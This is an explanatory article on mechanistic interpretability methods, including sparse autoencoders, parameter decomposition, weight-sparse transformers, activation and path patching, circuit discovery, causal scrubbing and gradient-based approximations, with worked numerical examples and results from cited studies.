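A network's functions can be distinct even when the sets of neurons that perform them overlap. A network may represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, which is a pattern of activity across many neurons. This is called superposition, and it is one proposed reason why individual neurons respond to unrelated concepts.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. It is a separate network that converts a vector of activations, x, into a much longer list of features, most of which are 0, and then reconstructs x from that list:

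x ≈ b + Σ f_i d_i

Here f_i is the strength of feature i, d_i is its direction, and b is a constant. Training reduces the reconstruction error and limits the number of active features, either by penalising their strengths or by keeping only the largest few.

A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct a network's activations using few features, which can affect which features get the credit. Suppose two neurons output (1, 1), and the autoencoder has features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). It can use the first two features at a strength of 1 each, or the third alone at 1.41. Both options reconstruct the activations, but training favors the second because it uses only one feature. If the network had computed two separate concepts that happened to occur together, the credit would go to a combination that the network never used as a unit.

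*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar concern that circuits built from learned features may partly reflect the choice of features rather than the model's own mechanisms. The circuits can also be very large. In one study the paper cites, explaining a behaviour took thousands of features and hundreds of thousands of connections. A full explanation also has to account for when each feature is active and how strongly.

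### Dividing the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights instead of its activations. In 2025, Braun and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, and Bushnaq and colleagues introduced stochastic parameter decomposition. Both methods write the weights as a sum of simple components and try to make each output depend on as few of them as possible.

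For example, suppose a layer multiplies its input by a matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). Here are two ways to split that matrix into components:

| Split | First component's rows | Second component's rows |
|---|---|---|
| By pattern | (2, 2) and (2, 2) | (1, −1) and (−1, 1) |
| By column | (3, 0) and (1, 0) | (0, 1) and (0, 3) |

For the input (1, 1), the layer outputs (4, 4). With the split by pattern, the first component produces all of that and the second produces (0, 0). For the input (1, −1), the second component produces the whole output. With the split by column, both components contribute to the output for each input. A method designed to keep few components active would therefore split the matrix by pattern.

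But if the layer receives only the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the split by column becomes preferable, because it uses one component at a time while the split by pattern uses two. The weights are the same in both cases, so the best division depends on the inputs as well as the weights. Decomposing a network using one kind of text may therefore give different components than using another kind.

The components of an exact decomposition add up to the network's real weights, which is an advantage over a sparse autoencoder, which usually leaves some of the activation unexplained. But both splits of this matrix are exact, so we can't use exactness to choose between them.

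### Training transformers with few connections

Gao and colleagues tried to make a network easier to divide into parts by setting all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero after each training step. The network starts with all its weights and becomes sparser over roughly the first half of training. The sparsest models keep about one weight in 1,000, so each neuron has only a few connections to trace.

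They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. To find the circuit for a task, they trained a mask that removes as many nodes as possible while the model still reaches a target level of performance. A node is a very small part of the model, such as one neuron or one channel of an attention head. They removed a node by fixing its output at its average value over the training data.

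At the same task performance, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from a dense model that predicted text equally well overall. Part of this difference may come from measuring size by the number of nonzero weights between the remaining nodes, because a dense model would have more of these even if its circuit had the same number of nodes. The reduction is still useful, since someone trying to understand the circuit has to trace those connections.

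The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, while another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over the preceding text, and checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a long list would dilute the average and make the model use too few brackets. The full model, with nothing removed, made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. The correct prediction is strong evidence for their explanation, because they had not used this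 failure to find the circuit.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. With the total number of weights fixed, making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

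They therefore also tried using a sparse model to study a dense one, training the sparse model alongside maps that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect, and they describe these results as preliminary.

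### How faithful the sparse circuits are

Removing everything outside a circuit preserves task performance, and removing only the circuit severely damages it, so the circuit is sufficient and necessary under mean ablation. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't make the circuit fully faithful.

They compare replacement with the mean to a stricter standard called causal scrubbing. Under this standard, if a node is irrelevant, replacing its output with any value it takes on the training data should do no harm. In early experiments, this was much harder to achieve with their circuits than replacement with the mean. Causal scrubbing also requires that any two values with the same supposed meaning be interchangeable, which was true for only some tasks.

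Gao and colleagues argue that mean ablation is unlikely to make circuits look better than they are, since unnatural activations should usually hurt performance. But it would miss the contribution of a node whose output is nearly constant across all Python code, just as it would miss that of the head that always signals a name.

They also adjusted the results in ways that may hide some of the computation. After removing nodes, they rescaled and shifted the model's logits to improve its performance, and they aren't sure this is principled. For the bracket circuit, they also removed apparently redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate. This seemed harmless when they checked, but they warn that rescaling can conceal superposition if used freely.

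### Whether modules make credit trustworthy

The comparison between sparse and dense models shows that credit can be easier to state in a sparse model, but not that it is more accurate. Both kinds of circuit had to reach the same task performance, and the sparse one was smaller. The bracket prediction, which the small circuit made possible, is better evidence of accuracy because an experiment on the full model confirmed it.

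Even separate modules can interact in their effect on the score. Suppose a retina network has one module for each side, and half the patterns on each side are objects. Removing a module fixes its output at "no object".

| Modules present | Correct when the goal is "both sides" | Correct when the goal is "either side" |
|---|---|---|
| Left and right | 100% | 100% |
| Left only | 75% | 75% |
| Right only | 75% | 75% |
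| Neither | 75% | 25% |

For "both sides", the interaction is 100 − 75 − 75 + 75 = +25, and each module has a Shapley value of 12.5. For "either side", the interaction is −25 and each module's value is 37.5. The modules are identical in the two cases and have no connections to each other, but each gets three times as much credit for "either side" because the network combines their answers differently. Credit also depends on what replaces a removed module's answer. If a removed module always reports "object", the "both sides" goal gives the same four scores as the "either side" column, and its interaction changes from +25 to −25.

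Modules are more helpful for crediting the parts inside them. A neuron in the left module can affect the final answer only by changing that module's output. To find exactly when removing the neuron changes that output, an investigator needs to test only the 16 possible patterns on the left instead of all 256 on the whole retina. If each module has ten neurons, testing every combination of removals within each of the two modules takes 2,048 versions of the network in total, compared with about a million for all 20 neurons together. The investigator can then measure effects that they would otherwise have to estimate from a sample.

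The 16 tests are enough only if the left module receives no information from the right half of the image. Otherwise, removing one of its neurons might have an effect that appears only with certain patterns on the right, and the tests would miss it. One way to check is to hold the left half fixed, vary the right half, and see whether the left module's output ever changes.

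## Replacing activations to trace causes in neural networks

Activation patching is a way to find where a network handles a particular piece of information. It copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another and measures the change in the output.

### Patching one activation

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". We can call the first the clean prompt and the second the corrupted prompt, which here means only that its answer is different.

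1. Run the network on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved clean value. Later layers then compute their outputs from the altered value.
4. Compare the new output with the first two.

The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". Suppose it is 3 on the clean run, −1 on the corrupted run and 1 after patching. The share of the behaviour that the component restores is

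(patched − corrupted)/(clean − corrupted) = (1 − (−1))/(3 − (−1)) = 2/4 = 50%

If one component scores 50%, a later component that passes on the same information may also score 50% or more. The components' scores can therefore add up to far more than 100%, so the other 50% isn't necessarily due to other components.

Ablating a component removes all the information in its activation, such as the language of the prompt and the name of the landmark. Patching lets the investigator choose which of these to change. Swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre in the prompt traces the landmark, while translating the prompt into Italian traces the language. Like mean ablation, patching misses a component whose activation stays the same, such as one that signals on both prompts that the answer is a city.

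The logit difference can also give a patch credit for damaging the network. If the damage makes "Rome" and "Paris" equally likely, the difference rises from −1 to 0, and the patch appears to restore 25% of the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking each answer's logit separately. They still trust the logit difference more than probabilities, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that a clean activation may be incompatible with the corrupted context around it, much as an ablation's replacement value can be.

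### Restoring and breaking

The investigator can also copy a corrupted activation into the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising, and they call copying a clean activation into the corrupted run denoising. Denoising tests whether the clean activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether that activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour. The two tests can give different results even in a network with only two relevant components.

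| What the behaviour needs | Clean A into the corrupted run | Corrupted A into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | No effect | Breaks the behaviour |
| Either A or B | Restores the behaviour | No effect |

Denoising alone will miss components that depend on each other, and noising alone will miss components with backups.

The order of the components matters too. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's examples, an early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into "Prize". Noising either one breaks the behaviour. Denoising the neuron restores it, because the neuron's clean activation already includes the head's effect. Denoising the head doesn't restore it, because the neuron also depends on "Peace", which is still missing.

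"Sufficient" therefore has a weaker meaning here than it did for the three-part program. C scores 0 when run alone, but copying its output from a working run into a broken one would restore all 60 points, because that output is the finished answer.

Sources also use the labels differently. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) uses them as Heimersheim and Nanda do, but Mechanistic Validity's *Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)* describes denoising as "necessity-oriented". Checking which run supplied the activation is safer than relying on the labels.

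### Causal mediation analysis

Patching is a form of causal mediation analysis, which separates the routes by which a cause produces an effect. In an example from Judea Pearl, a drug acts on a disease but also causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug therefore has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin, which is the mediator.

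In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) studied gender bias by treating a network's components as mediators. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio rose to about 13.

Write y(x, z) for the measured output when the prompt is x and one component has the activation it would have on prompt z. Let 0 stand for the original prompt and 1 for the changed one. Then:

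- Total effect: y(1, 1) − y(0, 0)
- Direct effect: y(1, 0) − y(0, 0)
- Indirect effect: y(0, 1) − y(0, 0)

Vig and colleagues also divide each effect by y(0, 0) to make different sentences comparable.

If prompt 1 is the clean one, denoising measures the indirect effect. Noising measures y(1, 1) − y(1, 0), which is the total effect minus the direct effect. The noising result minus the denoising result is

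y(1, 1) − y(1, 0) − y(0, 1) + y(0, 0)

This has the same form as the earlier formula for the interaction between two parts. In the Colosseum example, denoising restores 2 points. Suppose noising the same component lowers the logit difference from 3 to 2.5. The interaction is then 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, which suggests that other components can supply most of the same information. If noising lowered the logit difference to −0.5 instead, the interaction would be +1.5, and the component would depend on others. The direct and indirect effects sum to the total effect only if the interaction is 0.

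Investigators can run a network on the same sentence repeatedly and measure all four values of y, whereas in a drug trial nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

Vig and colleagues found that changing 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads had as much effect as changing all of them. The sum of the heads' separate effects was close to their joint effect. For neurons, the separate effects added up to only 4.0, compared with 112.3 when all of them changed together. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons act synergistically, but part of this gap may come from measuring bias as a ratio. If two neurons each double the ratio, each has an effect of 1, but together they quadruple it, for an effect of 3. Such multiplication matters much less for the heads, because the total effect on the sentences used for them was only 0.25. However, Vig and colleagues report that their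 results are robust to the choice of measure.

### Following a path

Patching a component changes the input to every later component that reads from it, whereas path patching changes the input to only one of them. Path patching is possible because each component adds its output to the residual stream. Suppose head A adds 4 to the stream on the clean run and 1 on the corrupted run, and everything else adds up to 10. Patching the connection from A to B changes B's input from 14 to 11, while every other component still receives 14.

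Path patching can distinguish two arrangements that patching whole components can't tell apart. Component A might affect the output only through component B, or A might affect it directly while B strengthens or weakens the signal. Patching the direct path from A to the output has an effect only in the second case. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) develops the method into a general way to state and test claims about where a behaviour is located.

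### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

The best-known use of path patching is on sentences like "After Anna and Tom left the shop, Tom gave the bag to". The task is called indirect object identification because the correct next word, "Anna", is the indirect object of "gave". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated such sentences from 15 templates. They made the corrupted versions by replacing the names with three unrelated ones, so that no name appeared twice.

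GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model. The two figures are compatible if the lower one counts an answer as correct only when the right name ranks above every other token.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, first patching the direct path from each head to the logits. Three heads had a large positive effect. They attended mostly to the right name and copied it to the output. The researchers then searched for heads that affected where those three attended, and then for heads that affected the ones found in that search. The resulting circuit had 26 heads in seven classes.

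| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "Tom" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Link the second "Tom" to the first and signal that the name is repeated |
| Induction | 4 | Produce a similar signal using the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "Tom" |
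| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Anna" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name when the name movers are missing |

To find out what information the S-inhibition heads carry, the researchers replaced their outputs with those from altered sentences. Reversing the information about which name was repeated lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77. Reversing the information about the position of the repeated name lowered it to −0.99, and reversing both lowered it to −3.16. The heads therefore carry both kinds of information, and position has the larger effect on the logit difference.

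When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, they were surprised to find that backup heads compensated, so the logit difference fell by only 5%. Later studies found this kind of self-repair in other models. Wang's team chose the eight backups by an arbitrary cut-off, and only four of them behaved much like the name movers before the removal.

The circuit also leaves out a large part of the computation. Wang and colleagues kept every MLP running. When they removed all the MLPs after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task.

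### Faithful, complete and minimal

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on corrupted sentences from the same template. They then applied three criteria. Let M be the full model, C the circuit, F the average logit difference, and C∖K the circuit with the components in K removed.

- Faithfulness: F(C) is close to F(M).
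- Completeness: for every set K of components in the circuit, F(C∖K) is close to F(M∖K).
- Minimality: for every component v in the circuit, there is some set K of the others for which removing v as well as K makes a substantial difference to F.

In the three-part program, A and C together form a faithful circuit because they score 60, the same as the full program. But if we remove A from both the circuit and the full program, the circuit scores 0 while the full program still scores 60 using B, so the circuit is incomplete. Adding B makes it complete, and B counts as necessary under the minimality criterion because removing it lowers the score once A is gone.

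The 26-head circuit had a logit difference 0.46 below the full model's, so it reproduced 87% of the behaviour. It passed the minimality test, although the required difference was only 1% of the original logit difference. It did well on the completeness test when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for sets that would expose a gap, they found some whose removal made the circuit and the model differ by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The model evidently has ways of doing the task that the circuit doesn't capture.

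A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads was more faithful than the one that included them. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, but it did worse on the completeness tests with random sets and whole classes. Leaving out negative components can make a poor circuit look good. Suppose a model has components that add 6 to the logit difference and others that subtract 3, for a total of 3. A circuit with half of the positive contribution and none of the negative one also totals 3, so it appears perfectly faithful.

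### Automating the search

Finding such a circuit by hand takes a long series of patching experiments. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automates the search. ACDC represents the network as a graph whose edges are the connections between components. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges, because each component can affect every later one.

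ACDC starts with the full graph, G, and works backwards from the output. At each component, it tries replacing each incoming edge's activation with the one from the corrupted run. It then compares the reduced graph's predictions with the full model's using the KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. If H is the current graph and e is the edge, ACDC removes e permanently when

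D(G‖H∖e) − D(G‖H) < τ

where τ is a threshold chosen by the investigator. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

The threshold limits the damage from each removal but not the total damage. With τ at 0.001, a thousand removals that each add 0.0009 would all be acceptable, but together they would add 0.9. As with delta debugging, the result can also depend on the order of the removals, and a removed component may still have been useful in the original network.

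Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. These edges included all five types of component in the earlier circuit. On the name task, ACDC missed the negative heads when it measured logit difference, because removing those heads improves the score. When it measured KL divergence, it found them only at very low thresholds. The results also depended heavily on the corrupted data.

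### Learning which edges to remove

ACDC starts from scratch for every behaviour. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a single policy that can prune circuits for many behaviours. For each behaviour, the method first uses a gradient-based estimate to select the 3,000 most promising edges in GPT-2 small. Then, at each step, the policy removes 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, removes all of one component's outgoing edges, or stops.

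The reward for each step is the change in

w(1 − k/3000) − λ max(0, f₀ − f)

where k is the number of edges left, f is the circuit's faithfulness and f₀ is a target slightly below the faithfulness of all 3,000 edges. The first term rewards small circuits. The second is a penalty that applies only when faithfulness falls below the target, and λ is large enough to make missing the target costly. Here f is 1 minus the circuit's KL divergence divided by the divergence with every edge removed, so a perfect match scores 1 and an empty circuit scores 0.

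Khadka trained the policy on twelve behaviours and tested it on seven others, where it found circuits of 480 to 1,175 edges without further training. Random circuits of the same size had a faithfulness of about 0. Earlier work had named 44 components for six of the test behaviours, and the circuits included 42 of them. This result is hard to judge without knowing how many other components the circuits included, since several hundred edges can touch most of the model's 144 heads.

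Brief extra training on each test behaviour improved the circuits. Policies that started from random settings produced circuits 1.3 to 3.3 times as large, even with more than twice as much training. This is good evidence that some skill at pruning carries over to new behaviours.

The policy doesn't yet reduce the total computation needed for the search. It needed about 2,500 runs of the model per behaviour on average, compared with about 8,300 for ACDC. But training the policy took around 600,000 runs, so it would have to be used on about 100 behaviours to save computation overall. The extra training takes another 40,000 runs per behaviour, which is more than ACDC's whole search. ACDC found smaller circuits for nine of the ten behaviours in Khadka's comparison, including one of 211 edges for the name task, compared with the policy's 1,123. The initial selection of edges also limits the method.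 Khadka had to exclude one well-known behaviour, induction, because a faithful circuit for it required about 16,000 candidate edges.

### Causal scrubbing

A faithful circuit shows which components are enough to produce a behaviour, but explaining the behaviour also requires identifying what information each component carries. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced the strict standard that Gao and colleagues' sparse circuits only partly met. It tests an explanation by treating it as a claim about which activations one can swap without changing the behaviour.

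In the "Nobel Peace" example, the explanation is that the early head passes on only the word "Nobel", the neuron combines this with "Peace", and nothing else affects the prediction. If this is right, the network should still predict "Prize" when we take the head's contribution from a run on "Nobel garden", the neuron's information about "Peace" from a run on "purple Peace", and everything outside the circuit from unrelated prompts. Ordinary tests of a circuit leave the activations inside it unchanged, so they can't check these claims about what the activations mean.

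This test is hard to pass because the explanation has to account for every detail that affects the output. For example, the unit that outputs 8 for a singular subject and 12 for a plural one might actually output between 7.5 and 8.5 for singular subjects, depending on the noun. If later layers use that variation, swapping the unit's activations between two sentences with singular subjects will change the prediction. "This unit represents whether the subject is singular or plural" is then a good summary but an incomplete explanation. A full test swaps many activations at once, so small omissions can add up.

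A vague explanation can pass causal scrubbing more easily than an informative one. At the extreme, the claim that every detail of the input matters to every component allows no swaps, so it gets a perfect score without explaining anything. Causal scrubbing scores are therefore useful only alongside a judgement of how informative the explanation is.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction tests whether a network carries out a stated algorithm. The researcher matches each variable in the algorithm to part of the network's activations, makes corresponding changes to a variable and its matching activations, and checks whether the algorithm and the network still give the same output.

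Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the proposed algorithm first computes s = a + b and then s + c. On the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the answer is 6. On 4, 5 and 9, s is 9. If we run the algorithm on the first inputs but set s to 9, it gives 9 + 3 = 12. If the network works the same way, it should also output 12 when we copy the activation that supposedly represents s from the second run into the first. If that activation actually represented b + c, which is 14 in the second run, the network would output 1 + 14 = 15.

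Both algorithms give the same answers on ordinary inputs, so investigators can only tell them apart by intervening. A correct result is stronger evidence than restoring the clean answer, because neither original run produced 12. But the match has to hold across many pairs of inputs and for every variable in the algorithm. With 1,000 inputs, there are a million ordered pairs for a single variable, so investigators have to test a sample.

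Researchers must also choose which matches between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations to test, which Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* calls a clear limitation. If they choose badly, a network that does use the algorithm can fail the test. Searching for a match automatically helps, but a flexible search may find one by chance, so researchers need to check the result on new inputs.

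Real networks also tend to follow a simple algorithm only approximately. Geiger (2025) therefore treats faithfulness as a matter of degree, and uses causal abstraction as a common framework for patching, mediation analysis and causal scrubbing.

Wang and colleagues' work on the name task shows how an algorithm can describe a network well but incompletely. They propose that GPT-2 small finds all the names, discards any that are repeated and outputs the one that remains. If so, the model should do worse when both names appear twice, as they do if "Anna had a good day" is added before the last sentence. With such additions, the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, compared with 0.7% normally. When the added sentence repeated the other name instead, as a control, the figure was 0.4%. Errors rose as predicted, but the model still preferred the right name more than three-quarters of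 the time. The algorithm doesn't explain this, because it would discard both names and have nothing left to output.

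## Faster approximations for large models

Activation patching needs a separate run of the network for every component on every prompt, so the number of runs rises steeply as networks grow and as researchers divide them into smaller parts.

### How many runs exact patching takes

| Parts to patch | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.1-8B | Imaginary network with 100 layers of 100 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 144 | 1,024 | 10,000 |
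| MLP layers | 12 | 32 | 100 |
| MLP neurons | 36,864 | 458,752 | Depends on the MLPs' width |
| Edges | 32,491 | 1,592,881 | About 150 million |

Each figure is the number of runs for one prompt. The edge count for GPT-2 small comes from *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), and the other two follow from the same counting rule. Each head has three inputs, and every earlier head and MLP has an edge to each of them. Doubling both the layers and the heads per layer therefore gives four times as many heads but about 16 times as many edges.

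On 100 prompts, patching every head and MLP layer in GPT-2 small takes 15,600 runs, while patching every edge in Llama-3.1-8B, a model that is small by current standards, takes about 159 million.

### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

Those counts cover patching one part at a time. Finding the smallest set of parts that produces a behaviour is harder, because even 20 parts have about a million subsets. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* whether an algorithm could avoid trying most of these subsets. They analysed MLPs, treating each neuron as a part.

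One of their problems is to find, for a given network and input, a circuit within a size limit that produces the network's output on its own, if there is one. They prove that this is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, and most computer scientists think that none exists. The problem stays hard if the network is shallow, or if the circuit may exceed the smallest one by up to a fixed number of neurons.

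If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem belongs to a class that is probably even harder. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why some circuits match the network on a test set but fail on other inputs.

An easier task is to find a working circuit and one neuron that is essential to it. The investigator can remove neurons in any order until the output changes. The neurons present just before the change form a working circuit, and the last one removed is essential to it. In the three-part program, removing A and then B would identify B and C as a circuit in which B is essential. In a large network, though, such a circuit may contain many useless neurons. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that ACDC, which removes one edge at a time, gets interesting results because it suits this easier task.

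These proofs concern the worst case. A trained network might have a structure that makes its circuits easy to find, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, by Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, avoids testing edges one by one by treating circuit discovery as an optimisation problem. Most of the faster methods, however, reduce the computation needed to estimate each part's effect separately, and those estimates don't determine which parts to combine.

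### Attribution patching

Neel Nanda's attribution patching estimates the effects of all the components at once from gradients, which measure how fast the output score changes as each activation changes. A single backward pass, which is also used in training, gives the gradient for every activation.

Let M(a) be the score when a component has activation a, and let a + δ be its activation on the other prompt. If the score changed at a constant rate, then

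M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M(a) · δ

Attribution patching estimates the effect of replacing a component's output on one prompt with its output on another. The estimate is the dot product of the change in output, δ, and the gradient of the performance metric with respect to that output. Suppose a component outputs (2, 5) on the first prompt and (4, 4) on the second, so δ is (2, −1). If the gradient on the first prompt is (0.5, −1), the estimated effect is 0.5 × 2 + (−1) × (−1) = 2.

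The calculation takes two forward passes, to record the activations on both prompts, and one backward pass, no matter how many components there are. To score an edge, the method multiplies the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input. Zhang and Wang scored all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small on 100 examples in 1.6 seconds on one GPU. Exact patching would have taken over 3 million runs.

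The estimate fails when the gradient changes between the two activations. Suppose a later part of the network outputs max(0, x − 1), where x is the activation to patch. Changing x from 0 to 3 raises the output from 0 to 2. But the gradient is 0 when x is below 1, so the effect estimated from the gradient at x = 0 is 0.

Starting from the other prompt gives a different error. The gradient at 3 is 1, so the estimated effect of changing x back to 0 is −3, while the true effect is −2.

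### Averaging the gradient along a path

Integrated gradients fixes this by averaging the gradient over the whole path from 0 to 3. The gradient is 0 for the first third of the path and 1 for the rest, so the average is 2/3 and the attribution is 2/3 × 3 = 2. In practice, the average is estimated from a limited number of points. With ten evenly spaced points (0.15, 0.45, ..., 2.85), seven have a gradient of 1, so the estimate is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1.

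Moving one component at a time along its path is slow. With ten points for each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads, one prompt takes 10,240 backward passes, and Zhang and Wang estimate around 25 GPU-days per task. Patching the heads exactly takes only 1,024 forward passes per prompt, so this approximation takes more compute than the measurement it approximates.

EAP-IG, which Michael Hanna, Sandro Pezzelle and Yonatan Belinkov introduced in 2024, avoids this by moving all the activations together. Evaluating ten points then takes ten passes, regardless of the network's size. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) calls EAP-IG the state of the art among intervention-based methods.

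However, moving everything together changes what the method measures. Suppose the output is a × b, and both a and b are 0 on one prompt and 1 on the other. Patching either one alone into the first prompt has no effect, because the other is still 0. On EAP-IG's path, a and b rise together, so the gradient for each rises from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5. Each component therefore gets a credit of 0.5. These credits add up to the total change of 1 and match the Shapley values, but they differ from the effects of single patches.

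### Relevance patching

Relevance patching keeps the speed of attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient computed using simpler rules. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) takes these rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for finding which parts of an input influenced a network's answer.

One rule covers activation functions such as GELU, which multiplies its input x by a factor Φ(x) between 0 and 1. The rule treats this factor as a constant, although it depends on x. When x changes from −1 to 2, GELU's output rises by 2.11. The gradient at −1 is −0.08, so attribution patching estimates a change of −0.25. The factor at −1 is 0.16, so relevance patching estimates 0.48, which has the right sign but is still far too small. In the max(0, x − 1) example, relevance patching gives 0, because the factor is 0 at the starting point.

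Another rule treats the number that divides the residual stream during normalisation as a constant. This ignores the rescaling that Rushing and Nanda found to be a source of self-repair, so only its results can justify the rule. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and relevance patching with exact patching on 100 pairs of prompts from the name task. The table gives each method's correlation with exact patching, with attribution patching first.

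| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |

Relevance patching had a higher correlation than attribution patching in 23 of 24 comparisons across eight models, with a large improvement for MLPs in GPT-2. Part of that improvement may come from GPT-2 small's first MLP, because attribution patching does badly there and a single large effect can dominate a correlation. Correlation also ignores errors in the overall scale of the estimates.

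The estimates are much less accurate for Qwen2-7B, the largest model. Even with relevance patching, they account for only 30% to 39% of the variation in the exact effects. These comparisons all use one task, so they don't show whether the model's size or something else about it is responsible.

Relevance patching also found circuits of learned features for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. These circuits were about as faithful as those found by integrated gradients with ten points, which takes several times as much computation.

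### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang keep the gradient and add a term for how it changes:

M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the matrix of second derivatives. If M(a) = a² and a changes from 1 to 3, the gradient term is 2 × 2 = 4 and the second-derivative term is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4. Their sum, 8, is the true change in M.

H would be enormous for a real network, but the correction needs only the product Hδ, which a second backward pass can compute without constructing H. On Pythia-410M, adding the correction raised the time per prompt from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds.

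Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of a patched neuron's own activation function differed from the curvature of the whole network by factors of 2 to 66, with almost no correlation between the two. The shortcut of correcting attribution patching with only the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750%. Most of the error in attribution patching therefore comes from how later layers respond to the patch.

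The second-order term can't correct the estimate for max(0, x − 1), because the curvature at 0 is also 0. Splitting the change into smaller steps helps. With five steps, starting at 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4, the last three have a gradient of 1, so the estimate is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. For smooth functions, using K steps divides the upper limit on the error by K².

The paper's main measure is the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

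| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected, one step | Corrected, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Not run |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | Not run |

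On the name task, five steps removed 82% of the error for Llama-3.1-8B. The correction also moved one head in GPT-2 small's circuit for the same task from 27th to 12th in the attribution patching ranking, closer to its rank of 7th by exact patching. But a single step more than doubled the error for Pythia-410M, because its activations differ too much between prompts for one step to work.

Factual prompts are a bigger problem. In a broader test of Gemma-2-2B's attention heads, the median error fell from 7.4% to 0.8%, but the five most important components still had errors of around 41% after five steps. Integrated gradients does no better, although it should approach the exact effect as the number of points increases. Either the score changes very unevenly along the path, or the gradient methods and exact patching measure slightly different things.

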